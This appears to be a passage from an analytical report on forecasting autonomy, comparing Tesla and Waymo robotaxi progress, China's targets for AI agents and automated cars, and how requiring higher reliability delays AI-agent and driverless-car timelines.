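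This implies that coverage will stay near zero for a long time, until the software is good enough to need no supervisor, and then grow as fast as Tesla can send out an update. The number of robotaxis in one year would then be a poor guide to the number in the next, and the forecast would depend on predicting when the software will be ready. Small errors in judging how reliable it must be can move that date by years. Musk could therefore have been so wrong without necessarily being insincere, because the software was always improving and each version could look like the last one that would need a supervisor.

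Waymo calls this belief a "false summit", a point that climbers mistake for the top of a mountain, in a statement reported in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026). Waymo has an obvious interest in saying so, and the strongest version of its claim is now wrong, because Tesla runs cars with no supervisor on board.

In 2026, however, Tesla has opened a few areas at a time, each with a boundary, much as Waymo does. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) notes that Fort Worth, which opened on 2 November, was Tesla's first new city in three months. Most of Tesla's cars are in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser, while California requires a driver. Even software that could drive anywhere would have to wait for permission state by state. Tesla originally intended to use customers' cars, but for now it runs its own fleet. Its Texas factory has installed capacity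 for a little over 125,000 Cybercabs a year. At that rate, a million would take eight years, and the two million that Musk eventually wants would take sixteen.

### Coverage at the end of 2026

Tesla put the Cybercab into service in Austin at an event on 3 September 2026. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla's cars had driven over a million miles unsupervised by then, up from 380,000 in late July. *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* (Kothari) lists the cities the Cybercab served in mid-November.

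| Measure | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| US cities with no one supervising in the car | 14 in September | 8 in November |
| Service area | Nearly 250 square miles added in late October | About 250 square miles in Houston alone |
| Vehicles | 4,488 (November) | Over 1,300 (December), some with supervisors |
| Paid trips a week | Over 500,000 (September) | Perhaps 70,000 (October), estimated from miles |
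| Miles a week with no one supervising in the car | 3.90 million (average, April to June) | 558,000 (best week to mid-October) |
| Total miles with no one supervising in the car | 271.3 million by the end of June | About 2 million by the end of September |

Waymo operates in more cities than Tesla, though less than twice as many. It has about 3.5 times as many vehicles, drives seven times as many miles a week and has driven over a hundred times as many miles in total. The number of cities is more useful to someone looking for a ride, while total miles are better evidence of experience. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) describes how Musk chose a narrower measure, weekly miles in Austin. Tesla drove 438,000 miles there in one October week, more than Waymo's average of 406,000, and Musk said it "was never a real contest". But Waymo's average was for the spring, because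 the company publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends.

The estimate of Tesla's trips assumes that Tesla drives as many miles per trip as Waymo, about 7.8 including miles without passengers. Nearly all of Waymo's public rides have no supervisor in the car, but Tesla's Bay Area rides have supervising drivers. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only in August that the whole Austin fleet appeared to have no supervisors, seven months after the first rides without them. Waymo's cars still get help from remote staff, who assisted them 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, according to Hubbard, or about four times per hundred rides.

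On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles without saying whether supervised miles counted. Some of the miles were probably supervised, or the fleet is larger than the crowd-sourced count of 1,300 vehicles. Unsupervised miles alone could have reached 10 million by that date if they had kept doubling about every 27 days, as they did between late July and the end of September, when they totalled 2 million (2 × 2^(63/27) ≈ 10). But Tesla would then be driving about 1.7 million miles a week, or nearly 1,300 per vehicle with a fleet of 1,300, compared with about 1,000 for Waymo's cars.

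Even the number of cities Waymo serves is uncertain. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas on the same day that others counted 14 cities, and by November reports ranged from 13 to 15. Area is a worse measure of Waymo's service. In the third quarter, the part of California covered by Waymo's filings with the state regulator grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298, but rides fell by 3%. The state had approved a larger territory that Waymo did not yet fully serve.

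Waymo's miles in California with no ride assigned rose by 50% that quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, or that Waymo was using cars to prepare for new areas. If the fleet has outgrown demand, Waymo could hit its vehicle target and still miss its ride target.

### When an incident reverses coverage

Coverage has sometimes shrunk abruptly, which none of the dates in the tables allows for. In August 2023 California let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented what happened. Two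 days later Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in every city.

Cruise went from full approval to no service in eleven weeks. It never resumed driverless rides for the public, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis after spending over $10 billion. In 2021, General Motors had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade. A forecaster who extrapolated from Cruise's growth in the summer of 2023 would have been wrong about every later date.

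Waymo has had a smaller reversal. It halted freeway rides in the spring of 2026. Miller (2026), in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, reports that more than a dozen incidents led to the halt and the June recall. Waymo began gradually restoring freeway rides at the end of July. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred it from freeways again, calling its driverless operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere, although the order applied only in California. Waymo still had no final fix at the end of November.

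*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that only five of Waymo's areas had freeway rides, so the number of cities stayed the same throughout. The effect shows up in Waymo's California rides, which averaged 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% fewer than in June, and rose to 357,000 in September once freeway service had partly resumed. Other things changed over the summer too, but a second pause makes a million weekly rides by New Year even less likely.

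Two US companies had hundreds of driverless cars by 2023, and one of them shut down its service within months. Two companies are far too small a sample to estimate how often this happens. But if the risk of a shutdown were 10% a year, a company would have only a 66% chance of operating for four years without one (0.9⁴). Most published schedules assume there will be no shutdown.

### Whether the errors are shrinking

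Tesla's delays fall from at least eight years for the 2017 promise to seven months for the one due in June 2025. Part of this decline occurs because recent promises have had less time to run late. A promise due at the end of 2025 can be at most eleven months late so far, however late it eventually turns out to be.

A fairer test is whether Tesla kept each promise within eleven months of its due date. It missed that mark for the cross-country drive and the million robotaxis, and so far it has not reached half the population. It met the mark for unsupervised rides in Austin and for the Cybercab, and by the end of July it had opened five of the seven cities promised for June 2026. Tesla has improved, but only on promises about a single product or a named city. It has not yet kept any promise about large scale, including one made as recently as July 2025.

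Waymo has also met its dates for opening cities more reliably than its fleet targets. It missed its first driverless opening by almost two years, but opened five cities on schedule in 2026. It fell far short of its 2018 fleet plans and is about to miss its plans for 2026 as well. By the time a company names a city, it has usually begun testing there and knows what remains to be done. A fleet target also depends on how many people want rides, how fast a factory can supply cars, and whether a regulator intervenes.

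Tesla's first two promises and the one for Austin all required a car that needs no human, which Musk dated to the end of 2017, then the end of 2020, then June 2025. The date moved by 7.5 years while 8.3 years passed, a slip rate of 0.9. In January 2025 five months remained, so the formula gives 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months, or early 2029. The first unsupervised rides came 12 months later, in January 2026. People who ignored Musk's dates had been right for eight years, but the formula's estimate was too pessimistic by about three years, at least for a small service in one city.

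### Ambitious dates as evidence

Defenders of such dates usually say they are meant to attract engineers and investors, not to serve as estimates. They argue that these people would not join a project due in fifteen years, and that their work brings the real date forward. The argument has some merit. Tesla raised its research spending by 69% to $2.76 billion in the third quarter of 2026 while its profit fell by 43%, which shareholders would probably not accept from a company that sold only cars. Waymo needs to convince lenders that a much larger fleet is viable before it can buy one.

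It is harder to say whether the dates made anything happen sooner. Waymo, which had plenty of money and made fewer promises, started driverless service more than five years before Tesla, while General Motors had both money and bold targets for Cruise. The dates also had a downside for Tesla's customers, who paid thousands of dollars for self-driving software from 2016 onwards. Some of them sold their cars before the software could drive without supervision.

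If the defence is right, it also makes the announced dates weaker evidence of when the technology will arrive. Suppose a chief executive would say "next year" 90% of the time if the technology were a year away and 70% if it were not. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that it was a year away should raise that estimate to only 12.5% after hearing the announcement.

Actions that would harm the company if it were wrong are more informative than announcements. Removing the safety monitors from its cars exposes Tesla to lawsuits and to the kind of crash that led to Cruise's closure. If a company that was ready would do this 90% of the time and one that was not would do it 5% of the time, seeing it happen would raise the same 10% probability that the company is ready to 67%. By that standard, Tesla gave forecasters its most useful evidence in January 2026, when it started running cars in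 Austin without monitors, which was more informative than nine years of announcements.

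## China's staged targets for agents and automated cars

China's government sets target dates for automated cars and also issues the permits, writes the standards and subsidizes buyers, whereas Tesla and Waymo need regulators to let their cars onto the road. China comfortably exceeded its target of driver assistance in half of new vehicles by 2025. But the engineering society that draws up the country's car roadmaps has cut its 2030 figure for self-driving vehicles from about seven million a year to about 100,000. For AI agents, the government wants more than 70% "penetration" by 2027, but it has not explained what it will count.

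### What 70% penetration could mean

The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, released its "AI Plus" plan on 26 August 2025. The plan's targets for 2027 are to integrate AI deeply into six fields, including industry, consumption and public governance, and to raise the penetration of new-generation intelligent devices and agents above 70%. The penetration target rises to above 90% by 2030. The goal for 2035 is to reach a new stage of the "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society", with no numerical target.

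The English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "penetration rate" for the 2027 stage and "adoption rate" for the 2030 stage. The Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), uses 普及率 for both, so the two stages presumably share one measure. The word means roughly how widespread something is and can apply to people, households, firms or products. The United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, notes that there is no guidance on how officials will measure it. The policy newsletter Geopolitechs takes the 2027 target to mean that over 70% of people in China will use such tools daily, as they came to use mobile payments between 2015 and 2018.

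The target also combines devices and agents in one figure. Suppose 80% of adults own an intelligent device and 30% use an agent. China would be past the target if the target covers people with either, but at least 40 points short if it covers only people with both, since they could make up at most 30% of adults.

The figure also depends on whether officials count sales or devices in use. If every phone sold from January 2026 qualified as an intelligent device and people replaced their phones every four years, qualifying phones would make up 100% of sales at the end of 2027 but only half of the phones in use. Counting organisations that have deployed agents would probably give a much lower figure, since only 17% of those in Gartner's survey had done so.

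The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) brings the national target forward by a year, aiming for over 70% penetration by 2026 and over 80% by 2027. If the city announces in early 2027 that it met the 2026 target, the statistic it cites will be the first hint of how officials measure "penetration".

A separate manufacturing plan, also translated by CSET, sets targets that are easier to count, including 1,000 high-level industrial agents and 500 typical applications. However, a ministry could meet the agent target by certifying agents that hardly anyone uses.

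### Two roadmaps for automated cars

The China Society of Automotive Engineers published version 2.0 of its vehicle technology roadmap in 2020 and version 3.0 in October 2025. China Daily reports that more than 2,000 experts worked on version 3.0, with guidance from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The roadmaps are partly forecasts and partly goals, because officials use them in planning.

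The table's stages for version 2.0 come from *Roadmap lays out path for connected vehicles* (Zhang, 2020) and *NEVs, HEVs to each account for 50% of China new vehicle sales* (Monika, 2020), and those for version 3.0 come from *汽车向智能移动空间演进* (Wu, 2025). Version 2.0 uses the terms partial, conditional, high and full automation, which correspond to Levels 2 to 5. Numbers of vehicles are converted to shares using total sales in 2025, about 34.4 million.

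| Stage | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 or 3 in 2025 | Over 50% of new vehicles | – | – |
| Level 2 or higher in 2030 | 90% of new vehicles (70% at Levels 2 and 3, 20% at Level 4) | Universal in new passenger cars | Up about 10 points |
| Level 4 in 2030 | 20% of new vehicles, or 6.9 million | On the scale of 100,000 new commercially operated vehicles, or 0.3% | Down by a factor of about 70 |
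| Level 4 in 2035 | Large-scale use across China | On the scale of a million new commercially operated vehicles, or 2.9% | Now has a number |
| Level 4 in 2040 | – | Universal in new intelligent connected vehicles | New stage |
| Level 5 | In use by 2035 | Begins to enter the market by 2040 | About 5 years later |

The society became slightly more optimistic about driver assistance and far more pessimistic about Level 4. "On the scale of 100,000" is vague, but even 999,999 vehicles would be only a seventh of the earlier figure. Part of the drop occurs because the newer figures cover only vehicles that businesses operate, such as taxis and trucks. Wu reports no figure for private Level 4 cars before 2040.

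We can express the cut as a delay by estimating when Level 4 would reach the old 20% share under version 3.0. Suppose Level 4 has 2.9% of sales in 2035 and 95% in 2040, taking 95% to mean "universal", and follows a logistic curve in between. Its share then passes 20% in late 2036, about six and a half years later than in version 2.0. The two roadmaps are five years apart, so the slip rate is about 1.3, meaning the date moved back about 1.3 years for each year that passed. The delay is shorter if many private Level 4 cars are on sale by 2035. The slip rate for Level 5 is about 1.

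The later stages also require percentage growth to speed up, when it usually slows as a product spreads. Going from 100,000 vehicles in 2030 to a million in 2035 means doubling every 18 months, and going from there to almost all new vehicles in 2040 means doubling every year. The 2040 stage therefore depends on private buyers switching to Level 4 very suddenly.

### How the targets for 2025 turned out

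China easily met the target for Levels 2 and 3. Wu cites ministry data showing that 7.76 million new passenger cars, or 62.58% of the market, had Level 2 driver assistance from January to July 2025. The Chinese news site Huanqiu gives 64% for the first nine months.

These figures cover passenger cars, whereas the target covered all new vehicles. Sales data in MarkLines' *Chinese Market Q4 2025* (2026) allow a rough correction, since 30.1 million of the 34.4 million vehicles sold in 2025 were passenger cars. If no truck or bus had Level 2, the share of all vehicles would be

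64% × 30.1 ÷ 34.4 = 56%

which is still above the target. Caixin Global (2026) reports a projection of 70% of new passenger cars by 2026, a share that version 2.0 expected four years later.

The figure in ChinaEVHome's *L2+ ADAS in 87.4% of China's New Energy Passenger Cars in Jan-April* (2026) needs more caution because it covers only new-energy cars, which are battery-electric, plug-in hybrid and fuel-cell models. New-energy vehicles had 56.9% of the market in May 2026. At that share, an 87.4% rate among them would mean that at least about half of all new cars had the feature. "L2+" here probably means Level 2 or higher, not the industry's hands-off "Level 2+".

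Level 3 cars contributed almost nothing because the ministry didn't approve the first two models until 15 December 2025, about two weeks before the target period ended. According to China Daily, one is a Changan sedan that can drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing. The other, from Arcfox, can do so at up to 80 km/h on certain expressways in Beijing. Both must stay in a single lane.

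The public couldn't buy either car for Level 3 use. Only the companies in the pilot could operate them, though people would be able to book rides (Huanqiu, 2025). The driver may look away from the road but may not close their eyes for long, leave the seat or unfasten the seat belt. Japan had moved to Level 3 much earlier. *主要国家和地区智能网联汽车技术与政策对比分析* (2025), a comparison of national policies, describes the Honda Legend of March 2021 as the first mass-produced Level 3 car with legal recognition.

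Level 3 has advanced slowly since then. In June 2026, an official of the engineering society called it the necessary route to mass-market automated driving, according to Gasgoo's *L3 is essential for mass commercialization of autonomous driving in passenger vehicles* (2026). By contrast, the World Economic Forum and BCG expect Level 3 to make up only about 3% of new car sales worldwide in 2035. In December, TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reported that the car maker BYD had permission to test Level 3 at expressway speed, which is still some way from selling it.

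### Robotaxi fleets and the 2030 stage

Version 2.0 also called for Level 4 vehicles to enter commercial service in limited areas by 2025, and China met this target. Robotaxis were already operating commercially in the Yizhuang area of Beijing when version 3.0 came out.

The fleets have grown quickly. Pony AI's *內幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未經審計財務業績* (2026) reports 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide's *內幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未經審計財務業績* (2026) reports over 2,300 a month later, including about 600 in the Middle East. The two companies therefore have at most about 4,500 robotaxis in China, about as many as Waymo has in the US. Baidu's Apollo Go, another major operator, covered 30 cities by October, according to Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026).

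To reach its target, Pony.ai must add 732 cars in the last quarter of 2026. WeRide added about 500 in the three months to October, roughly 200 of them in the Middle East. If both keep up this pace in China, they will add about 4,100 cars a year. To reach annual sales of 100,000 in 2030, that number would have to double about every ten months for four years. But the 2030 stage also includes trucks, buses and other companies' robotaxis. If those triple the starting figure, doubling every 16 months would be enough, which is close to the growth rate Berg Insight projects for the world's robotaxi fleet. The stage looks attainable, especially if the society counts small delivery vehicles.

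The 2035 target of a million sales a year is more ambitious. If annual sales grow at a constant rate from 100,000 in 2030 and each vehicle lasts five years, about 2.4 million would be in service in 2035. BCG's base case for China is 850,000 robotaxis, although that excludes trucks and buses.

Robotaxi economics are improving, but not always in ways that help China meet its target. Huxiu reports that the parts for Pony.ai's newest driving system cost 70% less than before, and that its cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen now cover their own operating costs. The company still made an operating loss of $68.7 million in the third quarter. WeRide earned over 90% of its robotaxi revenue abroad, where it had only about a quarter of its robotaxis. Some of that revenue may come from selling technology to local partners, but WeRide still has an obvious reason to send its next cars to Abu Dhabi instead of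 Guangzhou. Those cars will not bring China closer to its target if the society counts only domestic sales.

### How a target can make itself true

Sales of new-energy vehicles are the best evidence that Chinese targets can be reached early. In 2020 the society expected them to make up 20% of new vehicle sales in 2025 and 50% in 2035. They reached 47.9% in 2025 and, according to Argus Media, 58.5% in June 2026, about nine years before the society expected them to reach 50%.

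Government incentives for new-energy cars help to spread driver assistance, though that is not their purpose, because these cars are more likely to have it. PwC's *2025年中国汽车行业并购活动回顾及未来展望* lists a subsidy of up to 20,000 yuan (about $3,000) for people who replace an old car with a new-energy one, and a halved purchase tax, worth up to 15,000 yuan, until the end of 2027. If 87% of new-energy cars and 40% of petrol cars had Level 2 driver assistance, moving ten percentage points of the market from petrol to new energy would raise the overall share of cars with Level 2 by nearly five points.

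Standards make it easier for suppliers to build parts that fit many cars, and PwC's list includes plans to write or revise more than 140 of them for connected cars by 2030. Test zones let companies gain experience before they have a product to sell. The Shanghai Intelligent Connected Vehicle Testing and Demonstration Working Group's *上海市智能网联汽车发展报告（2025 年度）* (2026) describes permits for driverless tests and trial services with taxis, heavy trucks and buses. A new permit can also expand coverage almost immediately. Pony.ai received a licence for central Guangzhou in April 2026 and has since merged its two service areas there into one that covers more than 1,000 square kilometres.

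These tools work best when a product already exists and the main obstacle is its price or a missing permit. That was true of electric cars and Level 2 systems, and both beat their targets. Subsidies could not make 20% of new cars able to drive themselves by 2030, because the software wasn't good enough, and the society dropped that figure. The United States Studies Centre describes a similar split in an earlier industrial plan, which greatly expanded Chinese manufacturing but had mixed results in aviation and computer chips.

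This makes a met target hard to interpret as a forecast. If driver assistance would have reached 45% of new vehicles without government help and reached 56% with it, the 50% target was correct only because officials acted on it. When a target is beaten by a wide margin, officials may also have chosen one they were confident of beating.

AI Plus is closer to the Level 2 case, since agents exist and cost little to distribute. A government could greatly raise the penetration of agents by having phone makers install one on every new phone. That would not mean people used them for anything important, and the same is true of Gartner's count of applications with agents.

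### How a target can come true on paper

Officials can also meet a target by changing or stretching a definition. The Level 4 stage for 2030 now requires 100,000 commercially operated vehicles instead of a fifth of all sales. This was a sensible correction, but meeting the new target would be a much smaller achievement than the society predicted in 2020.

The 2025 target combined Levels 2 and 3, so China could meet it with Level 2 cars alone. The 2040 stage applies to new "intelligent connected vehicles", and a narrow definition of that term could exclude any car below Level 4. A claim of mass production can also rest on very few cars. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates* (2025) describes the country's first Level 3 plates, issued for three cars, as marking progress from testing to "official mass production".

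"Universal" is similarly open to interpretation. If the Level 2 share of new passenger cars rises from 64% in 2025 to 70% in 2026 and stays on the same logistic curve, it will be about 87% in 2030. Officials could reasonably call that universal or say it falls well short. The 70% is a projection, so the 2030 figure could easily be wrong by several points.

### Tighter rules after the March 2025 crash

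In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using driver assistance was in a fatal crash on an expressway, and the government has since tightened the rules. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that a compulsory safety standard for Level 2 driver assistance will take effect on 1 January 2027. The standard covers systems that keep to one lane, change lanes or follow a navigation route. Manufacturers must meet requirements for how the systems work, what data they record and how users learn to operate them.

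China now has mandatory safety rules specifically for Level 3 and Level 4 automated cars. Zhang (2026) reported them in August in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*. The final text, GB 44721-2026, was public by 1 September, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

Stricter rules could lower the measured share of Level 2 cars while making driving safer. If a tenth of the systems on sale failed the new standard and manufacturers removed them, a 70% share would fall to 63%. The rules for higher levels may instead raise the share of cars with those systems, because a car maker that knows what a Level 3 system must do can design one for sale instead of waiting for officials to approve individual models on named roads. The rules also help forecasters, because passing a compulsory test is better evidence that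 a car is Level 3 than a manufacturer's label.

### Newer stages for 2026 to 2030

The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), which covers China's new five-year planning period, repeats the national goal of over 90% penetration for devices and agents by 2030. Chongqing aims to reach 70% a year ahead of the national schedule.

According to Argus Media, a 2026 plan for China's car industry switches the target for new-energy vehicles from sales to vehicles on the road. They should make up 30% of the fleet by 2030, up from 12% of 366 million vehicles at the end of 2025. If the fleet stays the same size and few new-energy vehicles wear out, China would have to add about 13 million a year to meet the target. Manufacturers sold 16.5 million in 2025, including exports, so the target would require little growth in sales.

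The same measure would make the Level 4 stages look much slower. Buyers in China bought about 27 million new vehicles in 2025, and replacing the whole fleet at that rate would take more than 13 years. If all new vehicles had Level 4 automation from 2040 and few did before then, half the vehicles on Chinese roads would still lack it in around 2046.

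## Why required reliability moves the date

China's subsidies helped spread driver assistance but could not make cars reliable enough to drive alone. For AI agents, requiring 99% success instead of 50% delays the date when they can do tasks of a given length by about two to three and a half years, if their time horizons keep growing at the recent pace. Driverless cars need to be far more reliable than that. Showing that they cause no more deaths than human drivers takes at least 275 million miles of driving, so in practice a company can show this only after launching. Companies can launch earlier if people check agents' work or help stranded cars, but relying on those people limits how fast the service can grow.

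### A constant rate of failure

A simple model by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord converts a 50% time horizon into the horizon at any other success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. If the 50% horizon is H, the chance of completing a task of length t is

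p = 0.5^(t ÷ H)

and solving for t gives the horizon at success rate p:

t = H × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is therefore about 1/3 as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7 and the 99% horizon about 1/70.

An agent's failure rate would stay constant over the course of a task if the task consisted of many steps and a mistake in any one of them ruined the whole. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work just by working longer. If it has a 50% chance of getting through one day, it has only a 25% chance of getting through two.

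Ord found that his model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives 80% horizons that are a quarter to a sixth as long as the 50% horizons, so the model was already slightly optimistic.

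### Claude Opus 4.6 at 99%

Ord's model did much worse on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's first published estimate of its 50% horizon, in February 2026, was 14.5 hours. Ord's formula converts that to an 80% horizon of 4.7 hours, but METR's own fit gave an 80% horizon of 63 minutes.

The two curves differ even more at 99%. On METR's curve, the horizon at success rate p is

H × (1 ÷ p − 1)^(1 ÷ β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Horizons of 14.5 hours and 63 minutes imply that β is about 0.53. The table shows what each version of the estimate implies. METR's note on its modelling choices supplies the corrected figures, and the 99% column is calculated from the other two.

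| Curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's model, February 2026 estimate | 14.5 hours | 4.7 hours | 13 minutes |
| METR's curve, February 2026 estimate | 14.5 hours | 63 minutes | 9 seconds |
| METR's curve, corrected in March 2026 | 12 hours | About 70 minutes | 19 seconds |
| The same, adjusted for noisy task lengths | 7.6 hours | 76 minutes | 71 seconds |

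The corrections cut the 50% horizon by almost half but made the 99% horizon eight times as long. Both changes occur because the corrected curves are steeper.

None of the 99% figures is a measurement. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs 299 passes in a row on independent tasks, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. METR's suite has 228 tasks, only 66 of them in its group of very short ones. Running each task several times adds little, since an agent that passes a task once usually passes it again. METR gives similar reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon, and adds that the result would be more sensitive to broken tasks. If one task in a hundred were broken and couldn't be passed, an agent would have to pass all the others to reach 99%.

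The 99% figures are therefore extrapolations, and a few odd results can change them greatly. Removing the failures on tasks under 15 minutes, as METR did in the test described earlier, almost doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours, and raises the implied 99% horizon from 19 seconds to roughly four minutes. METR also cites research suggesting that people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. An agent that failed slightly more than 1% of the time, however short the task, would have no 99% horizon.

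### Whether the failure rate is constant

Ord withdrew the constant rate as his default assumption in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

p = e^(−(t ÷ λ)^k)

Here λ sets the length scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon, compared with 1/70 when k is 1.

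The Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well, but according to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. The gap is smaller for Claude Opus 4.6, where METR's corrected fits imply 99% horizons of about 8 seconds and 19 seconds. Ord calls horizons at 99% reliability "deeply uncertain" and notes that much useful work requires that level of reliability.

The failure rate may not actually fall during a task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve like METR's cannot show how the risk changes during a task, because it also reflects differences between tasks. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing per hour on half of all tasks and a 1% chance per hour on the rest. It completes 74.5% of one-hour tasks and 61.5% of two-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to drop from 25.5% in the first hour to 17% in the second, even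 though it is constant within each task.

If the risk of failure really falls during a task, an agent is most likely to fail at the start of every task. If instead some tasks are easier than others, an employer who can tell the two kinds apart can already get 99% reliability on the easier one-hour tasks. Restricting a robotaxi to certain streets works the same way. Zhao also cites a model by Moss in which the 80% horizon changes about tenfold depending on whether it refers to a typical task or to the average over all tasks of the same length.

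Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. An anonymous paper that Zhao discusses used them to correct for differences between tasks and found that the failure rate rises during a task. That result assumes the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. In Zhao's own experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made both less accurate on the first steps, so the assumption can fail.

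Experiments on other kinds of task don't agree either. *How Fast Do Agents Rot? (2026)* found that a constant failure rate gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. However, it compared that rate only with a straight line and a sudden threshold, so the result is little evidence for or against a slowly falling rate. *Beyond pass@1 (2026)*, based on 23,392 runs, concludes that success falls faster than a constant rate predicts. For example, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. At a constant rate, it would have completed 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed 22%. Averaged across all ten models, however, success fell more slowly than a constant rate predicts. The models completed 76.3% of short tasks, which predicts about 34% for the longer ones, or somewhat more after allowing for differences between models, but they completed 50.5%.

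### How long each extra nine takes

The doubling time converts a shorter horizon into a later date. If the 99% horizon is a seventieth of the 50% horizon, it reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. The table gives the delay, measured from when the 50% horizon reaches the same length. The last column uses METR's corrected curve for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Required success rate | Ord's model, doubling every 7 months | Ord's model, doubling every 3.6 months | METR's curve, doubling every 3.6 months |
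|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 90% | 19 months | 10 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 43 months | 22 months | 40 months |
| 99.9% | 66 months | 34 months | 60 months |

Kinniment and colleagues extrapolated that agents would complete 200-hour tasks, or five weeks of full-time work, with 50% reliability in July 2027. At 99% reliability, agents would reach that length in May 2029 under Ord's model and in November 2030 on METR's curve. If one forecaster predicts that agents will do five-week projects in 2027 and another predicts 2030, they may therefore be extrapolating the same trend but requiring different reliability.

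These delays hold only if horizons at every success rate grow equally fast. METR's original data support this up to 80%, with doubling times of 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%. OpenAI's internal figures don't support it, because the 80% horizon they imply barely grew between March and October 2026. At the five-month doubling time in those figures, the delay for 80% reliability lengthened from about 10 months to 15.

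### Miles without a death

The calculation that gave 299 tasks also shows how far a driverless car must travel. If a fleet causes deaths at a rate of λ per mile, its chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm). To conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, that chance must be no more than 5%:

e^(−λm) = 0.05

λm = ln(20) ≈ 3

m ≈ 3 ÷ λ

By the statistical rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is below a given rate per mile takes about 3 ÷ that rate in miles driven without a death. For the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND published this result in *Driving to Safety* (2016). A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the distance.

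That is the minimum mileage, because it assumes no deaths. One death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 43 years at the Waymo fleet's spring 2026 pace.

No company could produce this proof before launch, so the launch date depends on when a company and its regulator accept weaker evidence, such as simulation, test-track results and rates of less serious crashes. A large fleet can gather the proof faster. Waymo took more than five years after its public launch to log its first 271 million driverless miles, but at the rate it was driving in spring, it would cover the next 275 million in about 16 months.

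### Waymo's safety record

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco area, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The latest figures run to the end of June 2026. The crash counts in the table are calculated from the reductions Waymo reports, and the intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's own crash counts.

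| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 185 | About 1,026 | 82% | 79–84% |
| Airbag deployed | About 78 | About 435 | 82% | 78–86% |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

An earlier analysis in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo reports that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists, as well as 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

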